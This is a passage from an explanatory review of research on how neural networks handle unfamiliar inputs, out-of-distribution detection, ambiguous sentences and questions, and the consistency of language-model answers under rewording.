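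The second exception came from networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the photographs moved the predictions towards the constant guess, but scattering random black and white pixels over them moved the predictions away from it. These pixels also lengthened the hidden states and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, although they did not test this.

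In both cases the input is unlike the training data but strongly activates something the network learned from that data. How unfamiliar an image looks is therefore a poor predictor of what the network will do with it. This depends on how much of the image's hidden state lies in directions that the later weights respond to.

### Which conditions lead to which behaviour

The formula for a single region, f(x) = Vx + a, helps connect the two results. As an input moves outwards along a ray, Vx grows while a stays fixed, so differences between the entries of Vx eventually determine the output. Kang and colleagues instead used blurred, noisy or redrawn images whose pixel values stay in the normal range. For most of these images, the input-dependent part of the output shrinks, so the output depends mainly on the constants.

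| Network and input | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|
| ReLU classifier, input scaled up without limit | One logit outgrows the rest and confidence approaches 1 |
| ReLU or GELU network that predicts an unbounded number, without normalisation, beyond the training range | The prediction continues roughly along a straight line |
| Sigmoid network that predicts a number, beyond the training range | The prediction levels off at a value the data did not determine |
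| Image or text network, with blur, a new style or a new subclass | Predictions drift, on average, towards the best constant guess |
| Image network, with an adversarial change or noise that resembles a learned feature | Predictions can move away from the constant guess |

Rocha and colleagues accept Kang and colleagues' findings and limit their own claim about unbounded errors to networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalisation. They note that a softmax output can't diverge, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. A classifier can still be highly confident, though, because the logits behind the softmax can diverge, and the probability then approaches 1, as in the ray example.

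The effect of normalisation depends on its type. Layer normalisation rescales each hidden state to a standard size, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying an input by α. Batch normalisation uses fixed scaling factors once training ends, so it is an affine step and does not limit the size of the hidden state.

When a network's outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, the result is cautious only if that constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a network earns 1 point for naming the correct class, loses 4 for naming a wrong one, and gets 0 for declining. One network learned to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts these averages will decline. This network declined more often as the images became noisier.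 An ordinary classifier never declined, because no training label was "decline". The two networks did about equally well on familiar images and differed only on unfamiliar ones.

### Unfamiliar categories in an image classifier

Most of the images in those experiments still belonged to one of the network's classes. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested two categories that ImageNet doesn't include, microscope images and rangoli (decorative floor patterns from South Asia). They compared these with cats, dogs and cars in two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, using 100 images per category.

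For every image, they divided the hidden state just before the readout by its sum to get a list of shares, P. They averaged the hidden states of each category in the same way to get its typical shares, Q. They then measured how far P was from Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P_k log(P_k/Q_k), which is zero if the two match exactly.

Activations for rangoli and microscope images differed much more from the typical pattern for their category than those for cats, dogs and cars did. The calculation removes the overall size of the activations, so this effect is separate from the shrinking norms. The hidden states within a category vary in which neurons are active as well as how strongly. Part of the variation may come from the images, since two rangoli can look less alike than two cats.

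The predicted labels were scattered as well. The most common label covered only 22% of rangoli images in ResNet-50 and 14% in MobileNetV2. For microscope images, the figures were 15% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37–63% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 89–99% for cats, dogs and cars. This contrast is exaggerated because Ponde and colleagues merged cat breeds, dog breeds and car types into broad groups before counting, and most of the labels for unfamiliar images had no such group.

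The network could be drifting towards one constant prediction, with nearly the same probabilities for every rangoli, even though the top labels differ. If the output depended only on the biases, every rangoli would get the same label. But with 1,000 equally common classes, the constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1%. The logit margins are then tiny, so a slight influence from the image can decide the top label. The labels alone can't confirm this drift, since a network that was confidently wrong in many different ways would produce the same scatter.

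The method also detected some changes within a category. Ponde and colleagues built a typical pattern from photographs of Indian roads, and photographs of Turkish roads differed from it more than other photographs of Indian roads did. The Indian and Turkish photographs came from separate collections, so different cameras may explain part of the gap. Sleeping and standing cats, by contrast, gave almost identical results.

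### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

If unfamiliar inputs leave traces in a network, software might use those traces to reject the inputs before anyone relies on the network's answers. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers distinguish two kinds of unfamiliarity. In a covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data but belongs to a class the network was trained on, as when a network trained on photos of dogs receives a sketch of one. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the network was not trained on.

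The simplest detector treats an input as unfamiliar when the network gives its top class a low probability. This probability is called the maximum softmax probability, max_c p(c | x). The drift towards the constant guess gives some reason to expect the detector to work.

A second common detector uses the hidden state, usually from the layer just before the readout. It computes the average hidden state μ_c of every training class c and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far hidden states spread around these averages in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a hidden state h to the nearest class is

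min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a class's average, relative to the class's spread in each direction. Suppose a class has its average at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16, so the second point is much more unusual for that class.

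### Why these scores can miss a new class

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the maximum softmax probability measures whether the network is unsure which of its classes to choose, while the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the hidden state is unusual. Neither score measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data, and training only on familiar classes does not require the network to learn to tell the sources apart.

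They illustrate this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which classified those three with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the hidden states for cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. The shrinking-norm explanation would not predict much caution here either, since a dog probably activates the same directions as a cat.

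In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the problem lies in the score or in the hidden states. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on hidden states from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even with this advantage, the classifier made errors on new images, especially when the unfamiliar classes resembled ImageNet's. The classifier made fewer errors with larger networks, but on the hardest dataset, the AUROC for the largest DINOv2 model was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

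Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any method that uses these features. Their classifier was linear, so it shows only how well a flat boundary can separate the two groups. A curved boundary might do better, and the Mahalanobis distance produces curved boundaries. Their test also used only the layer before the readout, and earlier layers could contain information that this layer has lost.

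The gap between actual detectors and this classifier is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance performed more than 10 percentage points better on average when they kept only the most useful directions in the hidden states. But finding these directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions differed between datasets. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet, improved detection on that set but worsened it on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore can't know which directions to keep.

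Scores based on the output have the same limitation, and they can also make a familiar image seem unfamiliar when it is only ambiguous, such as a photograph containing several objects. Across 14 ImageNet networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. On images of striped textures, these scores were no better than chance.

The problem also appears in language. Li and colleagues tested a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset. At the same kind of threshold, output-based scores accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. Accepting QNLI examples is a clear failure because QNLI poses a different task, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a confident answer there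 may be appropriate if it is correct.

### Attempts to fix the detectors

One obvious remedy is to add a class for "anything else", but this class covers only inputs that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

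Another method, outlier exposure, trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. This improved detection of most of the new classes that Li and colleagues tested, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to assign low confidence to images it could otherwise have classified. Training for better detection can therefore make a network worse at classification, and under a covariate shift like this, the correct label is often more useful than a warning.

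Combining output-based and feature-based scores helped on some datasets and not on others. One objection to methods that measure epistemic uncertainty, including ensembles, is that more training data reduces uncertainty about the network's weights, but unfamiliar inputs can still occur.

Rejecting inputs that are improbable under a model of the familiar data can work less well when the model is accurate than when it is wrong. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data assigns low probability to numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far to the left of all the data assigns lower probability to larger numbers and reaches 0.92, the best possible result here. The wrong model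 does better because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be larger, on average, than the familiar ones.

Li and colleagues found something similar with real hidden states. They gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The modified distance described the familiar images less accurately but detected unfamiliar ones better.

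### What developers of detectors can reply

The best reply is that a detector can be useful without working for every possible input, and that current detectors don't use all the information a network contains. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make better use of the logits. They found that familiar images tend to produce one high logit and many low ones, while unfamiliar images produce flatter logits. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the highest logit and the others:

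(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{K} (z_1 − z_j),

where the K logits run from highest to lowest. A refined version leaves out the lowest logits, which differ little between familiar and unfamiliar images. Liang and colleagues report better detection than existing scores with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and with ordinary classifiers. Their tests included ImageNet-OOD, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used.

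LogitGap may also help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Suppose a photograph of two known objects produces the logits 8, 8, 0 and 0, while an unfamiliar image produces 4, 1, 1 and 1. The maximum softmax probability is 0.50 for the photograph and 0.87 for the unfamiliar image, so it wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. LogitGap ranks them correctly, with 5.3 for the photograph and 3 for the unfamiliar image. But if a dog produces the same logits as a cat, no score computed from the logits can tell them apart.

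Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap does at least as well as the maximum softmax probability, but with K classes the proof only covers softmax temperatures above 2(K − 1). For 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998. All the probabilities are then almost equal, and the two scores rank inputs in nearly the same order. The evidence for preferring LogitGap therefore comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

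*Catalyst* (2026) addresses the limits of the last hidden state. Image networks usually average their features over all positions in the picture before the readout, and most detectors use only this average. *Catalyst* also uses other information from the network and reports consistently better detection than recent competing methods. If that information distinguishes images whose averaged features overlap, some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible comes from using only the average. However, the network must have retained the information, and training on familiar classes does not guarantee that it will.

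Some developers accept that examples of unfamiliar inputs help, and design detectors to use whatever examples are available. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents such a detector for language models. The paper notes that developers can seldom find examples that fully represent what the model will meet in use, so its detector can work without any and adapts to however many it gets. This is a practical answer to the criticism because it doesn't assume that familiar data is enough. The detector's success still depends on how closely the examples resemble the inputs the model later receives.

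Some apparent failures of detectors come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar set included a class from the network's training data. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, so it usually ranked the "unfamiliar" inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones. Correcting the benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.911. The paper presents this result as a complement to the argument of Li and colleagues, not a rebuttal. It too finds a gap between detectors that have seen unfamiliar examples and those that haven't.

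These replies support using detectors on the kinds of unfamiliar input they have been tested on. They don't solve the problem with the dogs, where training didn't require the network to represent the difference that the detector needs. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, which generally improves detection because a network trained to distinguish more things is more likely to have learned the relevant difference.

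## Ambiguous inputs

Ambiguous inputs can be familiar to a network, although output-based detectors sometimes misclassify them as unfamiliar. A network might represent several readings of an ambiguous input at once, only one reading, or the ambiguity itself. Suppose an SAE has one feature for the riverbank sense of "bank" and another for the financial sense. If the network represents both readings, both features are active on the same occurrence of the word. If it represents only one, only that reading's feature is active, though the other feature may be active instead in the next sentence. If it represents the ambiguity, a third feature is active on ambiguous inputs, whatever their readings. A network could also represent both readings without representing that they conflict.

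Output probabilities are not enough to determine whether a network represents both readings of an ambiguous input or only one. A model that gives 60% to a word fitting one reading and 40% to a word fitting the other may represent both readings, or it may only have learned how often each word follows such phrases. Averaging activations over many inputs can also mislead. If a network represents only the financial sense of "bank" in half the sentences and only the riverbank sense in the other half, both features are active on average, even though they are never active together.

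### Two readings of one sentence

A garden-path sentence first suggests one structure and then turns out to have another. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" as the object of "signed" and expect a comma next. If the next word is "was", "the bill" is the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was sent on."

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used SAEs to find the features behind each continuation. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and repeated the main tests on Gemma 2 2B. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability than "was", so it favoured the first reading. The comma became more likely when they replaced "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, and less likely with "arrived", which can't have one.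 For "The guitarist knew the song", where the song may be the object or may begin a new clause ("the song was too long"), Pythia favoured the new clause.

To find the responsible features, Hanna and Mueller estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference between the two probabilities. This left 65 features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for those like the one about the guitarist. They labelled each feature by hand, based on the texts that activated it most. Most of the early features detect single words. One responds only to "the" and affected the preference, although that word fits both readings equally well. Many later features detect grammatical roles, and the table shows how these relate to the two readings.

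| Type of feature | Favours "signed the bill" when active at | Favours "the bill was ..." when active at |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | "bill" | |
| Subject detectors | | "bill" |
| End-of-clause detectors | "bill" | "signed" |

Changing these features reversed the preference. At "bill", the researchers switched the object detectors off and set the subject detectors to a high value. They also switched the end-of-clause detectors on at "signed" and off at "bill". Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The same changes also worked on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each type.

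In Gemma, similar changes also reversed which of the two continuations was more probable. But for sentences like the one about the guitarist, the newly favoured full stop had a probability of only 0.4%. Most of the probability must have gone to other tokens, so the intervention may have disrupted more than the model's choice of reading.

On the unmodified ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active in Pythia, with average activities between 0.27 and 0.41. These averages are weak evidence, because the selection method excluded any feature that was always inactive on these sentences. But at least some sentences must activate features for both readings, because on average over half of the features for each reading were active. If every sentence activated features for only one reading, the two shares could add up to at most 100%, so they could not both exceed 50%.

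A probe gave a similar result. It used the hidden states of the verb and the final noun to predict whether the noun depends on the verb, and it gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. Hanna and Mueller found that the probe relied on the same features, which suggests that its divided prediction doesn't just reflect its own uncertainty.

The features they found are only part of the mechanism. To measure how large a part, they removed all other features and compared the resulting preference with the full model's. A score of 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full preference. Pythia scored 0.20 on one sentence type and 3.48 on the other, where the selection had probably missed many features favouring the first reading. Getting close to 1 would take hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label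 by hand.

An SAE may exaggerate how differently a network represents garden-path sentences and ordinary ones. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared the representations of the subject, verb and object in ordinary sentences and in 50 garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. The similarities between SAE features changed sharply from one type of sentence to the other. Another way of dividing up hidden states isolates a component that captures what can be predicted from the preceding tokens. This component hardly changed, and *Priors in Time* suggests that it carries the information needed for parsing.

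*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) proposes that holding several readings might also explain why the resolving word surprises language models less than it surprises people. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability. Suppose "was" has a probability of 0.1% under the first reading and 30% under the second, and the readings have weights of 90% and 10%. A reader who keeps both gives "was" a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.1%, or about 5 bits of surprisal. A reader who has dropped the second reading gets about 10 bits. If the hypothesis is right, limiting a model to fewer parses should bring its surprisal closer to people's.

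### After the sentence resolves

People sometimes keep part of an interpretation that the rest of the sentence rules out. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that someone fed the chicken to the boy, who then smiled. Yet many people who read it answer yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken.

Hanna and Mueller tested whether a model repairs its first reading of a sentence or reanalyses the sentence. In their terms, a model repairs its reading if it keeps using some of the syntactic features it has already computed and ignores others. It reanalyses the sentence if it sets those features aside and works from the words, perhaps building new syntactic features. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about completed sentences and traced the features behind the answers. Pythia gave the same answer every time. Gemma was right on 83.3% of questions about sentences like the one about the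 guitarist and 70.9% of those about sentences like the one about the politician, compared with 50% for guessing.

The features behind Gemma's answers barely overlapped with those that determined the continuation. The two sets shared 0% of their combined features for one sentence type and 0.2% for the other. Changing the earlier subject and object detectors barely affected accuracy. Most of the features behind the answers were not about syntax. Some make "Yes" more likely and respond to phrases such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs nor reanalyses the sentence when it answers such questions.

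The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for the answers than for how Gemma reads the sentence itself. The experiment traced what produced "Yes" or "No", so Gemma might still revise its reading at the word "was" and then use a shortcut to answer the question. The sets of features were also far from complete (Gemma's scores for the continuation were only 0.07 and 0.23), and a more complete search might find more overlap.

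### Marking a question as ambiguous

A model can represent two readings without detecting that they compete, and Hanna and Mueller leave open whether language models detect this. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of ambiguity itself. They paired ambiguous questions with clearer versions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with a version that specified Russia.

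Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each question at layer 14 and trained linear probes on these averages. The probes were trained on 400 questions of each kind and were 91–97% accurate on 1,000 new ones of each kind. The researchers then ranked the dimensions of the hidden state by their weight in the probe, and added noise to the top ones to see how many the probe depended on. The probe depended on one dimension in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and on three in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the accuracy of new probes that used only those dimensions.

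| Model | Dimensions | AmbigQA questions | SituatedQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 92.0% | 96.9% |

Other methods reached only 47–62% on the same questions, where guessing gives 50%. Most prompted the model to judge whether the question was ambiguous or to ask for clarification. Another had the model rewrite the question more clearly and measured how much the model's uncertainty fell.

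These dimensions may reflect question length rather than ambiguity. The clear questions are the ambiguous ones with details added, so they tend to be longer, and Zhang and colleagues report no control for this. Averaging over tokens could make these dimensions depend on length. Language models often have a few dimensions with enormous values at the first token and ordinary values elsewhere. If one of these is 300 at the first token and near zero at the others, its average is about 30 for a ten-token question and 20 for a fifteen-token one, regardless of what the questions mean.

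That explanation would account for why so few dimensions are enough, why the same ones work on both datasets, and why accuracy levels off before layer 5. It also fits the results on TriviaQA, a set of mostly clear trivia questions that tend to be long. The small probes classified 89–99% of them as clear. Testing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length would help decide between the two explanations.

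In a causal test, Zhang and colleagues computed a direction separating ambiguous questions that a model had declined to answer from clear ones. They then shifted the selected dimensions along this direction while the model processed 500 ambiguous questions it had previously answered. The models declined or asked for clarification in 12–52% of cases. Shifting all dimensions raised this to 54–93%. Shifting the selected dimensions in the opposite direction made the models answer 17–56% of ambiguous questions they had declined.

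The test shows that these dimensions can influence whether a model answers, but not that they represent ambiguity. The direction contrasts declining with answering, and the researchers added a suffix to each prompt to reinforce the desired style of response. They compared the selected dimensions with larger groups of high-weight dimensions, not with random ones. In one example, the push made Gemma say that it had no real-time information about Iraq's prime minister, which is a reason for declining but doesn't identify two readings of the question.

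### Ambiguity directions and confidence

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used more closely matched pairs and avoided averaging over tokens. One of their pairs is "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". They recorded the hidden state at a fixed position near the end of the prompt and averaged the differences within pairs:

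v = (1/N) Σ (h_ambiguous − h_clear).

Subtracting one sentence's hidden state from the other's removes whatever the two sentences share. If one pair has hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 1) and another has (2, 4) and (0, 3), the differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1), and their average, v, is (2, 0.5). The researchers computed a separate direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity (lexical, syntactic, scopal and pragmatic), using 907 training pairs in total.

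They then shifted hidden states towards and away from ambiguity and measured the change in log P(Yes) − log P(No) when they asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous. A good direction should affect ambiguous sentences more than clear ones. The directions did this weakly, and worked best in the lower-middle layers. The prompt used to find the directions asked the same question, so they may partly represent a tendency to answer "Yes". The experiment doesn't show that a model represents ambiguity when nobody asks about it.

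In one example, the researchers asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. Pushing towards ambiguity made the model describe the question as slightly ambiguous and lower its stated confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5. The model also invented a 15th Dalai Lama as the second reading.

Pushing hidden states improved confidence estimates only sporadically, so Nikas and colleagues built the directions into a fine-tuning method called DART. It minimises

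(1 − λ) × (loss on the answer) + λ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²,

where h₀ is the original hidden state, h is the fine-tuned one, and P keeps only the part that lies along the four ambiguity directions. The weight λ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. When that probability is high, training mainly stops the hidden state from moving in any other direction. When it is low, training concentrates on getting the answer right.

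The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. LoRA is an ordinary fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. DART adds the penalty above to LoRA.

| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
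| Pushing hidden states | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 92% of the total reduction in error. The ambiguity directions also help, since random directions gave a higher error, and Nikas and colleagues found the same result on two multiple-choice tests. But on a second measure, which also reflects how useful the confidence is for decisions, DART and LoRA were almost equal on AmbigQA (0.778 and 0.777). The researchers did not compare the ambiguity directions with directions for difficulty or general uncertainty. They call any conclusion about whether models represent ambiguity preliminary.

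### The cost of spreading probability

While an input still has several possible readings, a language model should spread its next-token probability over the words that fit them. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that the more tokens a distribution covers, the harder it is to learn. They use "ambiguity" for any context with many plausible next tokens, so "the cat sat on the" counts even though its meaning is clear.

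The analysis considers only the readout. Each context i has an h-dimensional, unit-length hidden state e_i, and the readout computes probabilities over d tokens as softmax(We_i). The correct distribution gives probability 1/k to each of k tokens and zero to the others. In the first result, the hidden states and the sets of correct tokens are both random, so similar contexts don't have similar continuations.

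A simple rule for storing n contexts is W = β Σ z_i e_iᵀ. The constant β only sets the overall scale, and z_i is about 1 for the correct tokens and about 0 for the rest. Multiplying W by e_i returns z_i plus interference from other contexts, because their hidden states overlap slightly with e_i. The amount of interference follows from two facts:

1. Any given token is correct in about nk/d of the stored contexts.
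2. Each of these adds noise with a variance of about 1/h to that token's score.

The total variance is therefore about nk/(hd), relative to a signal of 1. With h = 100, d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, it is 0.1 if each context has one correct token and 1 if each has ten, when the noise is as large as the signal. Keeping the noise constant means storing fewer contexts as k grows, so

capacity ∝ hd/k.

Here hd is the number of readout weights. Real training can store more than this rule does, but Zucchet and colleagues prove that no linear readout can improve on the 1/k scaling by more than logarithmic factors.

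The second result concerns how many dimensions the hidden state needs, assuming the rest of the network can produce whichever hidden state suits the readout best. Suppose the hidden state has h = 2 dimensions and the output vectors of four tokens point north, east, south and west. North and east can share the top score, but north and south can't, because any nonzero hidden state that scores those two equally points east or west, and the token in that direction scores higher. Zucchet and colleagues show that covering every possible set of k tokens takes h ≥ 2k, so four dimensions are enough for any pair. If the hidden states are only close to ideal, the requirement grows by a factor of about log(d/k).

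The hidden states of OLMo-2 13B have 5,120 dimensions, enough for 2,560 equally likely tokens in the ideal case. The 2k limit therefore matters mainly for small networks, although imperfect hidden states make it stricter.

To test the theory, Zucchet and colleagues generated text in which each word depends only on the two before it, using probabilities estimated from word counts in a collection of children's stories. They trained a four-layer transformer on this text and compared its predictions with the true distributions. They measured ambiguity as the exponential of the entropy, which equals k for k equally likely words and about 2.8 for probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

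Among word pairs that occurred equally often, the model's predictions were less accurate for the more ambiguous ones. The model gave too much probability to words outside the correct set, so sampling from it will sometimes produce one of those words. Enlarging the vector that enters the readout helped mainly with ambiguous pairs, as the theory predicts. So did training on the full distributions instead of sampled words, which removes the noise from showing the model one possible next word at a time. Adding parameters to the rest of the network helped clear and ambiguous pairs about equally.

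Nobody knows the true next-token distributions of natural text, so Zucchet and colleagues used OLMo-2 13B's predictions as a stand-in and compared OLMo-2 1B's predictions with them. They estimated how common each context is by counting similar hidden states. At the same estimated frequency, the two models diverged more when the larger one spread its probability more widely across tokens (a correlation of about 0.61 on logarithmic scales).

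The main exceptions were rare contexts on which the two models agreed closely. In 61% of these, the next token completed a two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text, compared with 11% elsewhere. A model can copy such a continuation without having stored it. Natural language has other regularities that the theory leaves out, such as synonyms with similar continuations, and these should also reduce how much a model has to store.

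This evidence is weaker than the synthetic test. If the theory is right, the 13B model is least accurate in ambiguous contexts, so some of the divergence there may be the model's own error. The frequency estimate is also unreliable for rare contexts. On the synthetic text, its rank correlation with the true frequency was 0.92 with contexts weighted by frequency, but 0.24 with all distinct contexts weighted equally.

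### Images that divide human labellers

The dataset CIFAR-10H adds about 50 human labels to each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. According to *How many labelers do you have?* (2022), the labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the disputed images are typically low-resolution and could plausibly belong to several classes. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and a sharper picture of the same subject might resolve the disagreement.

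If 30 people label a picture "cat" and 20 label it "dog", a classifier that matches them gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares model uncertainty with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a dataset of facial expressions. Even a perfect match in the outputs would not show that the hidden state lies between the classes. Suppose the hidden states of cats average (2, 0), those of dogs average (−2, 0), and the readout uses the first coordinate, h₁, as the score for "cat" and −h₁ as the score for "dog". The hidden states (0, 0) and (0, 10) both give each class 50%, but only the first lies between the classes. The second is far from both, as the hidden state of an unfamiliar input might be.

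*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two scores that could help distinguish these cases. Both estimate how densely training examples of a class surround an image's hidden state in the layer before the readout. The ambiguity score compares the predicted class with its strongest competitor, and the atypicality score measures how well nearby examples of the predicted class support the prediction. However, the scores are designed to find misclassified inputs, and a classifier can misclassify an image even when all the labellers agree on it.

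There seems to be no direct evidence yet on whether the features of disputed images fall between the classes. Researchers could test this by computing both scores on CIFAR-10H and comparing them with the share of labellers who chose each class. They would need several separately trained networks, because each network might place an image clearly in one class, and the disagreement would then appear only between networks.

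## The same question reworded, translated or run again

A model can give different answers to a clear question on a familiar subject when someone rewords it, translates it or asks it again. One common measure of consistency is the share of pairs of rewordings that get the same answer. For example, ten rewordings make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If seven rewordings get answer A and three get answer B, 21 pairs match on A and 3 match on B, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%, although 70% of the answers are A. With the same split over a very large number of rewordings, the figure would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. The same calculation works for repeated samples from one prompt, and researchers use such samples to estimate uncertainty.

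### First measurements on factual statements

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) applied this measure to BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. They collected 328 templates for 38 relations, such as "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]". They inserted a subject for X and let the model choose Y from a list of possible answers for that relation.

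BERT-large was the most consistent model, giving the same answer on 61.1% of pairs. Its consistency varied widely between relations, from 92% for capital cities to 44% for owners. When asked where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw came from, BERT-large answered Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the template. It got 48.1% of facts right with a standard template, but only 29.5% with every template. It was more consistent on facts that it got right with at least one template (65.2%) than on the others (48.1%).

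A model can be consistent without being accurate. A program that always gave the most common answer for a relation would be 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to make similar predictions for different templates, which raised consistency on new relations from 58.2% to 64.0% and also raised accuracy slightly. When they left out the ordinary language-modelling part of the training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

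### Newer models

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that later models need fewer carefully written examples but remain sensitive to phrasing, output format and the tools available. Recent studies use different tasks and measures, so it is hard to tell how much later models have improved on BERT's 61.1%.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers before and after a sentence was paraphrased. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except the base version of Qwen-7B, where it was above 0.71. The paper concludes that models treat equivalent sentences as unrelated inputs. This conclusion may be too strong, because correlation ignores how much the probabilities differ. The probabilities (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26) have a correlation of −1, although the model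 is almost evenly split between the four answers both times.

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) tested GPT-5 and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B, on cancer staging, which classifies how far a cancer has spread. They made 355 systematic changes to cases that physicians had checked. Changing only the prompt format shifted accuracy by over 50%, and models sometimes gave a definite stage when the case didn't contain enough information to determine one.

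By contrast, *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* found almost perfect agreement between ChatGPT 5's repeated runs on cancer staging (κ = 0.96, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The two results are compatible because a model can give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated and a different answer when the format changes.

Some format changes go beyond rewording and alter how the model works on the problem. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, asking MedGemma to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7%, and adding worked examples lowered it by 11.9%, although both are commonly recommended prompting techniques.

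*PSF-Med* (2026) tested six medical models that answer questions about X-rays. Rewording a question changed the answer between 8% and 58% of the time, depending on the model. A low rate can be misleading, because models given only the question, without the image, could also achieve one by relying on what is usually true of such questions. A consistency test for these models should therefore also check whether the answer depends on the image.

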